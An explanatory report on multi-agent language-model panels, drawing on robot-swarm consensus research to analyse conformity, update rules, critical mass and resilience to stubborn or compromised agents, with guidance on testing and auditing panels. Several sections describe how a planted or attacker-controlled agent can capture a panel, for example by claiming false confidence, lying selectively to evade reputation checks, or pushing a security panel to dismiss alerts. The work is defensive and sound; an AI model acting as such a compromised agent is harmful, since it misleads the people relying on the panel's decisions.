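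Mixed groups were less prone to biased agreement. Okawa compared groups of three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3) with a group containing one of each, while adding an artificial preference for one option. The final margin ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed one. Models differ in how strongly they respond to the same majority, which softens the group's overall response. Mixing sampling temperatures also reduced bias in the investment and judging tasks.

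The equation assumes that every extra peer adds the same pull. De Marzo and colleagues found that β fell as the list of peers grew, so the equation cannot replace measuring conformity with the number of peers the panel will use. Conformity also varies with the task. The GPT-4.1 models had a fitted λ below zero on a test of gender stereotypes, yet GPT-4.1 Nano amplified its bias when choosing investments.

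### Settings for a panel

Every agent should answer before it sees any peer's answer or a running total, and the designer should store those answers. Robots benefit from a similar delay. In *Simple individual behavioural rules for improving the collective behaviours of robot swarms* (Talamali, 2020), simulated robots measured an option for some time before recruiting others, and waited longer if its quality seemed low. Swarms of 200 chose the best of six options in at least 93% of runs at every noise level tested, provided the other options were no more than 90% as good. Robots that interacted strongly from the start decided quickly but often wrongly, and those that interacted too weakly often failed to decide.

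If the agents will have no new evidence after their first answers, a vote is usually better than a debate, so the number of visible peers hardly matters. If they can run tests or search for sources between rounds, showing each agent two or four peers' answers is a reasonable starting point, because adding its own answer gives an odd number of opinions. Each agent's answers should also be shown to the same number of peers, because an agent read by many others has more influence, and a consensus is easier to overturn through it.

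One exchange is a sensible default. Okawa's groups locked in within one or two exchanges, and Fadel and colleagues' groups lost half their variety by about the third round. Choi and colleagues found little or no gain in accuracy from further rounds. A designer who wants more rounds should choose the limit on one set of labelled questions and test it on another, to avoid picking one that did well by chance.

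### When to stop

Agreement is useful evidence while the answers are still independent. If each agent is right with probability p and both options are equally likely beforehand, a lead of d votes gives the leading option odds of

[p / (1 − p)]^d

If each agent is right 80% of the time, the leading answer is right 80% of the time when it is ahead by one vote, 94% when it is ahead by two, and 98.5% when it is ahead by three. Only the size of the lead matters, so a vote of six to three is as strong evidence as a vote of three to zero.

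A designer can use this to stop early by asking one agent at a time, without showing it other answers, until one option leads by three. In the nine-agent example with independent errors, this rule needs 4.8 answers on average and is right 98.5% of the time, slightly better than a fixed vote of nine. With the shared misconception, it is right only 85% of the time, about the same as the vote, so it saves computation but doesn't correct the shared error.

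After agents have read one another's answers, agreement no longer provides this information. Under the rule in which each agent follows three random peers, a large group reaches 97% agreement after two rounds whether it starts 80% right or 20% right, but in the second case it agrees on the wrong answer. A debate that stops at 95% agreement would end after two rounds in both cases, and you couldn't tell from the final tally which group was right.

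Talamali's simulated swarms stopped when 80% of the robots supported one option, and counted as undecided if they didn't reach that level within a time limit. A panel of nine language model agents could copy this by requiring eight votes. The time limit is worth keeping because it lets the panel report that it has not decided. The 80% threshold is riskier to copy, because robots keep measuring as they approach it, while the agents may only be rereading one another.

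A better rule is to continue the debate only while agents add new evidence, such as a test result or a source, and to end it at a fixed limit regardless. The designer then compares the final vote with the stored first answers. If both favour the same option, the margin among the first answers is a better guide to confidence than the final margin. If the first answers split five to four and the final vote is nine to nil for the side that was behind, the panel should accept the reversal only when a check outside the discussion supports it. Otherwise, it should report the question as undecided and pass it to a person or to a system with better evidence.

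## Testing an update rule against stubborn or compromised members

In the calculations so far, every agent answers honestly and can change its mind. A real panel may contain a zealot, an agent that never changes its answer. A jammed sensor can turn a robot into a zealot, and a planted document, a careless instruction or an attacker can do the same to a language model agent. Copying works poorly when there are zealots, so swarm engineers have looked for update rules that work better.

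### Two agents that are always wrong

Suppose two of the nine agents always give the wrong answer, while the other seven are still right 80% of the time and err independently. A vote is then right only if at least five of the seven are right. Adding the chances of five, six and seven gives

0.275 + 0.367 + 0.210 = 0.852

so the vote's accuracy falls from 98% to 85%.

| Agents that are always wrong | Accuracy of the vote of nine |
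|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 33% |

If the honest agents share the misconception described earlier, two agents that are always wrong lower the vote's accuracy only from 85% to 83%. Most of that panel's errors are on misleading questions, which it would get wrong even without those two agents.

Copying does much worse. If each of the seven honest agents copies a random member of the nine, their expected share of right answers shrinks by a factor of 7/9 each round, because the other two never give the right answer. The share falls from 0.80 to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.38 over three rounds. After just one round, a vote is right only 49% of the time. With a single zealot, the share shrinks more slowly, by a factor of 8/9 each round. In either case, the group eventually becomes unanimous and wrong, and it stays wrong because no one is left with the right answer to copy.

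With zealots on both sides, the group never settles on one answer. The expected share of honest agents with the right answer moves toward the share of zealots that hold it. If one zealot holds the right answer and two hold the wrong one, the expected share approaches a third, however accurate the honest agents were at the start.

### Cross-inhibition in equations

Let x and y be the shares of the group that support options X and Y and can still change their minds, and let z_x and z_y be the shares of zealots for each. If the two options are equally good, support for X under copying changes at the rate

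dx/dt = y(x + z_x) − x(y + z_y) = y·z_x − x·z_y

The flexible members' influence on one another cancels out, as it does without zealots, so only the zealots' influence remains. Even a few zealots can therefore control a large group.

Cross-inhibition adds a share u of undecided members, the only ones who can be recruited:

dx/dt = u(x + z_x) − x(y + z_y)

dy/dt = u(y + z_y) − y(x + z_x)

Reina and colleagues analysed the case with the same share of zealots, z, on each side. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the lead of X over Y grows at the rate (u − z)(x − y), so a lead grows as long as undecided members outnumber one side's zealots. At an even split, the group is in equilibrium when X's flexible supporters, Y's flexible supporters and the undecided members each make up (1 − 2z)/3 of it. That share exceeds z only if z is below 0.2, so the group can break a tie as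 long as zealots make up less than 40% of it in total.

The 40% limit applies only when the zealots cancel one another out. If they all support Y, then X can keep its supporters only if u = y + z. Substituting this into the second equation gives

3u² − (1 + 2z)u + z = 0

which has a solution only if z is at most 1 − √3/2, or about 13%. An attacker who controls several agents would presumably give them all the same answer, so this lower limit is the safer one to plan for.

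Similar calculations give limits for the other rules. For example, under the majority rule with three random peers, a message is right with probability s = h(1 − z), where h is the share of honest agents that are right and z is the share of all members that are always wrong. The next value of h is 3s² − 2s³. The table shows how many always-wrong members a large group can withstand if 80% of its honest members start out right.

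| Rule | Largest share of always-wrong members |
|---|---|
| Copying one peer | None |
| Majority of 3 peers | 11% |
| Cross-inhibition | 13% |
| Majority of 5 peers | 16% |
| Majority of 9 peers | 21% |
| One vote on independent answers | 37% |

One zealot in a panel of nine is 11% of the group. Two are 22%, which exceeds the limit for every rule except the single vote. With two zealots, cross-inhibition only slows the decline in correct answers. Ignoring chance, after three rounds 47% of the honest agents would be right, 21% would be wrong and the rest would be undecided, compared with 38% right under copying. After six rounds, 27% would be right under cross-inhibition and 18% under copying.

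### One hundred robots

Reina and colleagues tested the two-sided case with 100 Kilobots, cheap robots about 3 cm wide, in an arena one metre square. Every 30 seconds, each robot read the last message it had received from a neighbour within 10 cm. The options were equally good, the swarm started evenly split, and each run lasted an hour.

| Rule | Zealots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 4 | Undecided for most of the hour, with brief and unstable majorities |
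| Copying | 20 | No agreement |
| Cross-inhibition | 20 | Quick agreement that lasted |
| Cross-inhibition | 30 | Large majorities that changed sides more than once |

The swarm wavered with 30 zealots, although the theoretical limit is 40. The equations still predict a lasting majority with 30 zealots, but the winning option has the support of about 66% of the swarm, compared with 79% with 20 zealots. The equations describe an infinitely large swarm, and in a group of 100, chance can overturn the smaller lead more easily.

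Each row of the table comes from a single run, so the experiment is a demonstration and doesn't measure how often each rule fails. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since neither option was better. But the difference between the rules is large and agrees with the equations and with simulations of 200 members.

### Tampered messages and private discoveries

Information that doesn't reflect what the group thinks can come from a zealot, from an attacker who alters messages between honest members, or from something a member finds out for itself. In a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, Zakir and colleagues showed that all three have the same average effect in a large group. At each update, a robot uses information from one of these sources with probability η and from an ordinary peer otherwise. If two of nine members are zealots, or if an attacker rewrites two messages in nine, η is 2/9.

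Zealots and tampered messages have equivalent effects on average, so a designer can use results about zealots to roughly estimate the effect of tampered messages. This equivalence can fail in small groups or where members meet only their neighbours. In a language model panel, for example, a tampered message might reach all eight peers at once.

The protection also depends on how a robot responds to contrary information from outside the group. If the robot becomes undecided, as it does after a contrary message from a peer, cross-inhibition still produces a clear majority with η up to about 0.4. If it switches straight to the new opinion, the limit is only about 0.17. A language model agent that replaces its answer as soon as a search result contradicts it resembles the second, less robust version.

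Zakir and colleagues ran 24 trials with 50 Kilobots, with three trials for each combination of update rule, quality difference and bias in the outside information. They used the less robust version. The results followed the trends in their models, but the outside information in these trials came from the robots' own readings of the floor. The paper's conclusions about zealots and tampering rest on the mathematical equivalence and on earlier work.

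Cross-inhibition also reached decisions faster than copying, and its speed barely changed between 50 and 250 simulated robots, while copying slowed down. Both rules worked less well with more options. With five options and an equally likely source of outside bias for each, cross-inhibition deadlocked at a lower η than with two. With more than three options and any outside bias, copying rarely produced a sizeable majority. The limits for two options are therefore too high for a multiple-choice question with four or five.

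In AlphaGalileo's *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus*, Reina attributes the benefit to "a moment of indecision". Undecided members stop advertising, which weakens the smaller group more because its members meet opponents more often.

### Locking in the worse option

The same mechanism can protect a wrong decision. A lone member that discovers the better option will almost certainly receive a contrary message and fall silent before it can recruit anyone. By contrast, a large group whose members copy each other will eventually switch to the better option if supporters of that option advertise for longer.

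Reina and colleagues measured this difference in simulations that started with everyone supporting the worse option. Copying with quality-based advertising overturned the decision quickly. Cross-inhibition often failed to do so in a reasonable time when the options were similar in quality, but it did better when one was much better than the other.

A moderate number of zealots, evenly split between the options, can make cross-inhibition more accurate. The zealots for the better option keep recruiting undecided members, so the group can no longer settle permanently on the worse option. Zakir and colleagues found the same effect with other kinds of outside influence and recommend adjusting the amount of influence to the situation. Too much reduces the majority for either option.

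A language model panel can get this benefit more safely through the earlier safeguard of having some agents answer afresh each round. Planting a zealot for each answer would guarantee that one agent argues for a falsehood, and the designer would not know which agent.

The choice between rules also depends on who acts on the result. Zakir and colleagues recommend cross-inhibition for robots that must act without supervision, such as those choosing which chemical spill to contain first. If a person reads the result, the slim majorities and long delays that copying produces can be a useful sign that the options are hard to tell apart. An update rule that forces a panel to agree hides that information from the person it reports to, unless the designer keeps the panel's first answers.

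### Members that can and cannot judge quality

De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues (2021), in *Robot swarm democracy*, asked how much it helps if the flexible members can judge the options. Their simulated swarms of 1,000 contained zealots and two kinds of flexible members. Informed members advertised an option for a time proportional to its quality, while uninformed members advertised every option for the same time. Zealots for the better option always made up 1.25% of the swarm, while zealots for the worse one ranged from 0% to 50%.

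When no flexible member was informed, the worse option won under copying almost as soon as it had more zealots than the better one, even if the better option was twice as good. The swarm withstood more zealots when all the flexible members were informed. De Masi and colleagues put the point at which the worse option starts to win at roughly 10%.

That figure depends on the difference in quality. Let q be the quality of the better option divided by that of the worse one, and leave out its few zealots. If b and a are the shares of flexible members that support the better and the worse option, copying gives

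db/dt = q·a·b − b(a + z)

This balances when a = z/(q − 1), so the better option keeps more than half the group as long as

z < (q − 1) / (2q)

The limit on zealots opposing the better option is 25% if that option is twice as good, 10% if it is 25% better, and 5% if it is 10% better. These limits fit De Masi and colleagues' finding that a larger number of informed members is needed when the options are similar. They also fit the team's tests with 20 Kilobots, in which a much better option could still win with about 25% zealots against it.

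With the majority rule, a swarm with few zealots could settle on either option. An average over runs then hides this risk, since 60% average support may mean that the swarm chose one option in six runs out of ten and the other option in four.

These limits assume that zealots advertise honestly for the option they hold, but a compromised agent can claim to be certain. Under cross-inhibition, if right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones, the limit for always-wrong members rises from 13% to 30%. If those members also claim the higher weight, the limit is 18%. Two such agents in a panel of nine (22%) would exceed it, so weights protect a panel only if members cannot set their own weights.

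Uninformed members sometimes help. De Masi and colleagues describe a 2011 study of animal groups by Couzin and colleagues, in which a minority with strong preferences could impose its choice, but adding uninformed individuals returned control to the majority. In De Masi and colleagues' own swarms, uninformed members made it easier for zealots to win. The two results are compatible because uninformed members respond to how many others hold an opinion, not to how strongly they hold it. They therefore weaken any minority that relies on the strength of its opinion, including one that is confident because it has better evidence.

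*Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues, 2026) suggests that uninformed members can also delay a split in a group. In its mathematical model, leaders pull the group in two directions while uninformed members add only resistance to rapid change. This resistance did not change how much conflict the group could absorb in principle. The modeled group is choosing a heading, so it can compromise by going between two targets. A two-option question has no option in between, so the result is a weak reason to add uninformed agents to a panel.

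### Combining rules

Reading more messages makes a member harder to mislead but takes more computation. *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals* (Antonic, Zakir and colleagues, 2024) uses equations to study swarms in which some members copy one peer and others follow the majority of eight messages. The stubborn members, called zealots, broadcast as often as possible. They either all support the worse option, to make the swarm choose it, or split between the two options, to prevent a decision.

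Swarms that relied on the majority rule withstood both attacks better, but not every member had to use it. When members switched opinion directly, as many as 15% to 20% of them could copy a single peer without making the swarm's decisions worse. Until about half the swarm used the majority rule, each extra message read improved decisions two to four times as much as it did after that point. The designer of a language model panel could similarly save tokens by showing most of the answers to only some of the agents.

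Antonic and colleagues also found that cross-inhibition loses its advantage when members follow a majority. Under the majority rule, groups made better decisions with fewer resources when members switched opinions directly than when they became undecided first. However, in simulations of 100 robots by Canciani, Talamali and colleagues (*Keep calm and vote on*), majority-based cross-inhibition was among the most resilient rules against zealots and the most resilient against contrarians, which always adopt the less popular opinion.

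The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Antonic and colleagues modelled an infinitely large, well-mixed swarm choosing between two options. Canciani and colleagues simulated robots that had to discover up to six options and could talk only to their neighbours. Both found that hearing more peers helped, so the majority rule has stronger support than adding an undecided state to it.

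In tests with four options, Canciani and colleagues also found that five zealots among 100 robots were enough, under most of the rules, to make the swarm choose an option only 40% as good as the best. The zealots had a head start because they broadcast at every step, while the other robots began without an opinion and had to search for options. A language model agent that posts its answer before its peers have finished would have the same advantage, which is another reason to collect all the first answers before showing any.

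### Making false reports costly

None of these rules identifies the zealots. Antonic and colleagues mention two kinds of defence that do. One detects members whose reports differ from the rest. The other uses smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that no single robot can alter, to find misbehaving robots and cut off their influence. They tested neither because both need more computation than their simple robots could provide.

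A made-up deposit scheme shows how a penalty could work in a language model panel. Each agent starts with three tokens and stakes one on every answer. If the answer is right, the agent gets the token back plus half a token, and if it is wrong, the agent loses the token. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time gains 0.2 tokens per question on average, while an agent that is always wrong has none left to stake after three questions.

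The scheme needs a way to check which answers were right. If it uses the majority's answer instead, it will penalize the few agents that avoid a shared misconception, and the panel will gradually lose its best members. Flagging unusual reports has the same weakness. An attacker can also answer honestly until an important question comes up, so a good record doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Test questions with known answers can screen out agents that are always wrong, but they offer little protection against selective lying.

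### An undecided state for language model agents

An undecided language model agent can solve the problem again instead of adopting the next opinion it receives. When an agent receives a contrary answer from a peer, the system withdraws the agent's current answer so that no peer can read it. The agent then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains neither answer, and adopts the result.

In the nine-agent example with two always-wrong agents, suppose each honest agent reads one random member's answer per round and works the problem again if that answer differs from its own. Suppose also that each new attempt has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the last. The expected share of honest agents that are right then rises from 0.80 to 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88 over three rounds, because wrong agents read a different answer more often than right ones do and so make more new attempts.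 If the honest agents had copied the answers they read, the share would have fallen to 0.38.

The effect on the vote is much smaller. One round raises its accuracy from 85% to 87% and requires about three extra answers. Adding three honest agents instead would provide as many answers and raise accuracy to 92%, counting a tied vote as right half the time. Working the problem again is therefore a safer way to handle disagreement than copying, but collecting more independent answers is a better use of computation when the designer can do so.

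Like other fresh attempts, it also fails when the agents share a misconception. On the misleading questions, one round would lower the honest agents' share of right answers from 20% to 9%, unless they can consult a source or a tool.

No published experiment appears to have given language model agents cross-inhibition and then added zealots. In the closest work, *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to act as every member of a group. Each agent sees only its own information and short records from its neighbours. These records show how much support and conflict a claim has, and they expire after a while. An agent can commit to a claim, drop it when contrary evidence arrives and build a replacement.

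Late in a task, Zou and colleagues introduced evidence that contradicted the agents' decision. They counted a group as recovered if the conflict reopened the decision and the agents then built a new answer that the evidence supported. With their full training method, groups recovered in 88.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% when the model had only learned to imitate good decisions. Recovery collapsed when they removed either the handling of conflict or the ability to withdraw a commitment. When they stopped old records from expiring, most groups still recovered, but more slowly.

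These results show that language model agents can use a reversible commitment, and that reversibility matters when the facts change. They don't show that it protects a group against a stubborn or dishonest member, because the contrary evidence was genuine and the system checked that new records matched that evidence. Zou and colleagues warn that malicious messages could spread through such a group.

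### Testing a panel

A designer can run the missing test on a small scale, using a set of questions with known answers and a script that makes one, two or three of the nine agents give a fixed wrong answer in every round. The scripted agents should also give a plausible argument and claim full confidence, as a real attacker would. Otherwise, the test would make the panel look safer than it is.

The designer then compares a vote on the first answers, ordinary debate, and debate in which a challenged agent works the problem again. The designer should track the honest agents' answers round by round, separately from the final vote, because only these answers show whether the zealots are persuading them. Some runs should place zealots on both sides, because an update rule that resists a one-sided attack may still leave the panel unable to decide. The test should therefore count runs that end without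 a decision as well as wrong answers.

If a panel with one compromised agent loses more right answers than it gains through revision, its members should vote before they read one another's answers. The size of the committed minority needed to overturn an established consensus among language models is a separate question, because these models respond to peers differently from every rule in the table.

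## Estimating how many committed agents can move a language model group

The limits for robot swarms follow from update rules that engineers wrote. For language models, researchers have to find the critical mass by experiment. This is the smallest fraction of committed agents that overturns an established consensus, and results range from one agent in 48 to two thirds of the group. In other experiments, committed agents kept a group from agreeing but did not persuade it to adopt their position.

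### The naming game

Most of these measurements use the naming game, the word-matching task described earlier, which was designed to study how a population comes to share a word. When two agents meet, both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last few meetings but does not mention a wider group. Although each agent only tries to match its current partner, the whole group usually settles on one word.

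In the classical version, simulated agents keep lists of words instead of memories. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) describes the rules. A speaker says a random word from its list. If the listener doesn't have the word, it adds the word to its own list. If it does, both agents delete all their other words. An agent that hears a rival word therefore holds both for a while, much like an undecided robot under cross-inhibition. The critical masses are also similar, at about 10% for the classical game according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) and 13% for cross-inhibition.

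People seem harder to move. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which 194 people in ten groups first agreed on a name for a face. Bots making up 15% to 35% of each group then pushed a different name. The tipping point was about 25% of the group.

### From one agent to two thirds of the group

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran this test on four language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Every ordinary agent began with a memory full of successful meetings that used the old word, and the committed agents always chose the other word. The critical mass ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 70B (16 agents in a group of 24).

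The critical mass also depended on which word the group had agreed on. Each model had a "strong" word that groups tended to settle on, and overturning a consensus on that word took more committed agents than overturning one on the weak word. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weak word without any committed agents.

Testing a single agent's first choice would not have revealed this preference, because Llama 3.1 chose the letters Q and M about equally often when its memory was empty. The preference appeared after two failed meetings. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next 45% of the time. When the letters were swapped, an agent without a preference would have chosen M 45% of the time, but Llama 3.1 chose it 85% of the time.

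The figures for different models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings and the others five. For most models, a flip also counted only if it happened within 30 rounds. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found that in the classical game a group flips quickly when its share of committed agents is above the critical mass. Below the critical mass, the time to flip grows exponentially with the size of the group. This delay protects a large population, but chance could still flip a panel of nine fairly soon.

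### Position in the network

Passaro and colleagues measured how the critical mass depends on the committed agents' positions. They simulated 10,000 agents, using the same recorded choice probabilities from four models as in their tests of speed. For each setting, they ran the simulation 200 times with a given fraction of committed agents and counted the runs in which the group flipped. They then raised or lowered the fraction until they found the smallest one that flipped the group in at least half the runs.

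| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass, very uneven network | Median critical mass, nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Most connected | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The differences almost disappear if the committed agents are measured by their share of links instead of their number. On the very uneven network, the most connected 2.5% of agents have 55 links each on average, compared with 8.6 for all agents. Their share of all link ends is

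0.025 × 55 / 8.6 = 16%

A random 16% of agents has about 16% of the link ends. The least connected 35% have about 4.1 links each, or 17% of the link ends. On the nearly even network, the share is about 13% for all three positions. The share of conversations that involve a committed agent therefore seems to matter more than the number of committed agents.

These medians combine four models, eleven pairs of words and both directions of change. Individual results varied widely. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the old consensus collapsed without any committed agents. In seven others, the group changed only when every member was committed.

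Most of the simulated models were also easier to tip when each agent had only four partners. With randomly placed committed agents, Phi-4's median critical mass was 10% to 13% with four partners, depending on the direction, and 26% to 29% when any agent could meet any other. Llama's strong word was an exception, at 31% with four partners and 24% when any agent could meet any other. Fewer links give a well-informed minority more time to recruit its neighbours, and they can give a committed minority the same advantage.

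### More than two options

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass for every pairing of eight words. With a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move a population from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A model therefore has no single critical mass, because the value depends on the particular change of opinion.

Adding a third word could raise or lower the critical mass, even when no committed agent promoted that word. The most helpful third word gave the largest reductions for changes that were hardest with two words. In some populations, no committed group could move the agents directly to a given word, but they could reach it in two stages. These cases were uncommon, and fewer than 10% of two-stage routes needed a smaller total commitment than the direct change.

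*Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) likewise found that, in the classical naming game, a smaller committed minority is enough to move the group when the other agents hold more varied opinions. A designer who tests a panel only on two-option questions may therefore overestimate its safety on four-option ones.

Flint and colleagues also found that the critical mass varied substantially from run to run in small populations. The designer of a nine-agent panel can use thresholds for thousands of agents to decide what to vary in a test, but not to predict how many compromised agents the panel can withstand.

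### From arbitrary words to opinions and decisions

The naming game has no correct word. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli explain that they chose equivalent options to limit the influence of what the models already know. An agent loses nothing by switching words and may gain points by matching more partners. On an arithmetic question, however, abandoning the right answer is an error, and the agent can check by redoing the sum. The critical mass could therefore be higher for answers that agents can check, but lower when the committed agents support a misconception that the others already find plausible.

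De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer to real disagreements by testing nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them about politics or social policy. They described each agent's response with the curve

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

As before, β is the strength of conformity and m is the margin between the camps. The agents' own preference is h, which β multiplies in this version. Suppose that a fraction p of the whole group is committed to the first option. In a large group, the margin settles where

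m = (1 − p) tanh[β(m + h)] + p

A consensus on the second option lasts only while this equation has a solution in which that option still leads. With β = 1.9 and no preference, that solution disappears when p reaches about 15%, which is the critical mass. With h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split picks the first option 59% of the time, and the critical mass falls to 9%. With h = −0.1, the critical mass rises to 21%. A mild preference can therefore make the critical mass more than twice as large in one direction as in the other.

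If β is below 1, the group has no tipping point. With β = 0.8, no preference for either option and 10% of the group committed, about 63% of the ordinary agents end up supporting the committed agents' option. They return to an even split if the committed agents leave.

In some cases, the change outlasted the committed agents. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 of them to 50 ordinary agents running Gemma 3 27B, making up 41% of the group. On a question about gender policy, the group changed sides and did not change back when the committed agents left. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect, because the model's own preference was too strong. In theory, a group at β = 1.9 can stay on the side it prefers less only if h is below about 0.24. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the theory's condition for lasting reversals with Gemma 3 27B, and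 about 30% did with GPT-5 mini.

### Forecasting capture before it happens

A designer may be able to use a panel's ordinary records to estimate the effect of committed agents. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 agents running Llama 3.1 8B decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The agents earned points for matching their partners and remembered five meetings. In runs without committed agents, the researchers measured how often an agent dismissed the alert after seeing zero to five partners dismiss it.

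They then calculated how often agents would meet a dismissing partner if some members always dismissed, and looked for the dismissal rate that would reproduce itself. With two, four and five committed agents, the forecast rates for the honest agents were 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%, and the measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. But the measured rates varied so little that a constant guess of 65% would also have met the researchers' five-point margin for success.

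Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured if at least 75% of its honest agents chose dismissal for three rounds in a row. After the committed agents left or honest agents replaced them, the average dismissal rate moved back toward its original level. De Marzo and colleagues found lasting reversals instead, probably because Magistrali and Shani's agents responded less steeply to their peers. The curve fitted to those responses was just shallow enough to rule out a second stable state, but its margin of error included slopes steep enough to allow one.

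Letting honest agents share their reasons was an unreliable defence. On one alert, three committed agents arguing for dismissal raised the dismissal rate by 21 points when honest agents' reasons were hidden, but the rate fell by 2 points when those reasons were visible. On another alert, visible reasons made dismissal more common even without committed agents, and the groups reached capture sooner. The evidence on both alerts was borderline, so dismissing either one was not clearly wrong.

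### Committed agents that only prevent agreement

Dhayalkar got a different result when simulating 10,000 agents using responses measured from small models. The stubborn agents always reported 95% confidence that the claim under discussion was true, even if it was false. When they made up 10% of the population, average confidence shifted by at most 15 percentage points, but consensus became much rarer.

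| Model | Runs reaching consensus, no stubborn agents | Runs reaching consensus, 10% stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |

The definition of consensus may account for part of this drop. Dhayalkar required the standard deviation of the agents' confidence to be below 0.12. If that figure includes the stubborn agents and all the others agree on a confidence of x, the standard deviation is

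√(0.1 × 0.9) × |0.95 − x| = 0.3 × |0.95 − x|

Even if the ordinary agents all agreed on 30%, the standard deviation would be about 0.2 and the run would fail the test. An audit should therefore measure agreement among the ordinary agents alone. The small change in average confidence doesn't depend on how agreement is defined, and it is better evidence that the stubborn agents failed to persuade the rest.

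*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested live agents on an even simpler task. Groups running Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B had up to 50 rounds to agree on a number that one of them had proposed at the start, and no agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Without any disruptive agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Just telling Qwen3-14B agents that malicious agents might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

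The researchers then added one to four disruptive agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one sharply reduced the number of successful runs. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and few ended in agreement on an invalid result. But these disruptive agents had instructions to prevent agreement, whereas committed agents in the naming game promote one option. The stopping rule also helped the disruptive agents, because two thirds of all members had to vote to stop. With four disruptive agents among twelve, one honest agent voting to continue could keep the discussion going.

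A group can also stay divided without any committed or disruptive members. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash play the naming game with ten letters. Each agent had three fixed partners. In networks with tight clusters, partners matched 89% to 94% of the time by the end, but different clusters often used different letters, so a high rate of agreement between neighbours does not mean the whole group agrees. Longer memories left more letters in use.

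### What decides between capture and deadlock

The task and the update rule explain much of the difference. In the naming game, agents have no reason to keep a word once their partners stop using it. Dhayalkar's agents discussed factual claims without a reward for matching, and their confidence drifted toward a level that depended on the model. When that level was below 95%, the stubborn agents had to keep counteracting the drift.

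Simple copying shows how such a pull produces deadlock. Suppose that ordinary agents copy a random member 80% of the time and otherwise return to their own belief, while 10% of the group is committed to the opposite belief. The share of ordinary agents that hold the committed agents' belief, s, settles where

s = 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9s)

which gives 29%. If they never returned to their own belief, the committed agents would eventually convert them all.

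| How the agents respond | Likely effect of committed agents | Closest swarm model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow clear majorities | Little change below the critical mass, capture above it | Majority rule |
| Hold both options for a while after a contrary message | The same, with a critical mass of about 10% to 13% | Cross-inhibition |
| Copy peers but often return to their own belief | Lasting disagreement | Voter model with private information |
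| Copy peers while committed agents support both sides | Lasting disagreement | Voter model with zealots on both sides |

The majority rule's predictions come close to some of the naming game results. Its limit for agents that hear five peers is 16%, the same as Passaro and colleagues' median for randomly placed committed agents with a memory of five meetings. The exact match is partly luck, because their results varied so much between words. The swarm models explain why a tipping point exists, but a designer has to measure the language model's preferences to locate it.

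If some agents in a network have many more links than others, committed agents with many links can win over the group more easily. Clusters in the network make it easier for parts of the group to settle on different answers. An agent that connects two clusters receives conflicting answers, and in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment such agents matched their partners less often than other agents did.

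### Auditing a panel

An audit should begin by mapping whose answers enter each agent's prompt. The designer can then calculate what share of the messages read in a round comes from each agent. If nine agents all read one another, each supplies 8 of the 72 messages, or 11%. If eight agents read only a coordinator and the coordinator reads all of them, the coordinator supplies 8 of the 16 messages, or 50%. The map should also include any agent that writes summaries for the others, since a summary that everyone reads gives its writer the same influence as a coordinator.

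The designer can then reuse the earlier test questions and fixed wrong answers, with all the options the panel will face in use. This time, the most connected agent switches to its fixed wrong answer only after the panel has agreed on the right one. The designer can repeat the test with the fixed agent at an average position and at the least connected one, then increase the number of fixed agents. In a panel of nine, each additional fixed agent raises the fixed share of the group by about 11 percentage points, so the number of agents is clearer to report than a percentage.

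The usual definition of critical mass is too lenient for a safety limit. Under that definition, one fixed agent that overturns the right answer in 20% of runs is still below the panel's critical mass, but few users would accept that failure rate. Rare failures also take many runs to find. A panel that never flips in 60 runs could still have a true flip rate of up to about 5%.

Some runs should start from a wrong consensus with one agent committed to the right answer, because a panel that resists every minority will also resist a member that has found an error. The designer should then remove the committed agents and continue for a few rounds to see whether the panel recovers. If it doesn't, removing a compromised agent in real use will not be enough, and the panel will have to restart without the old messages.

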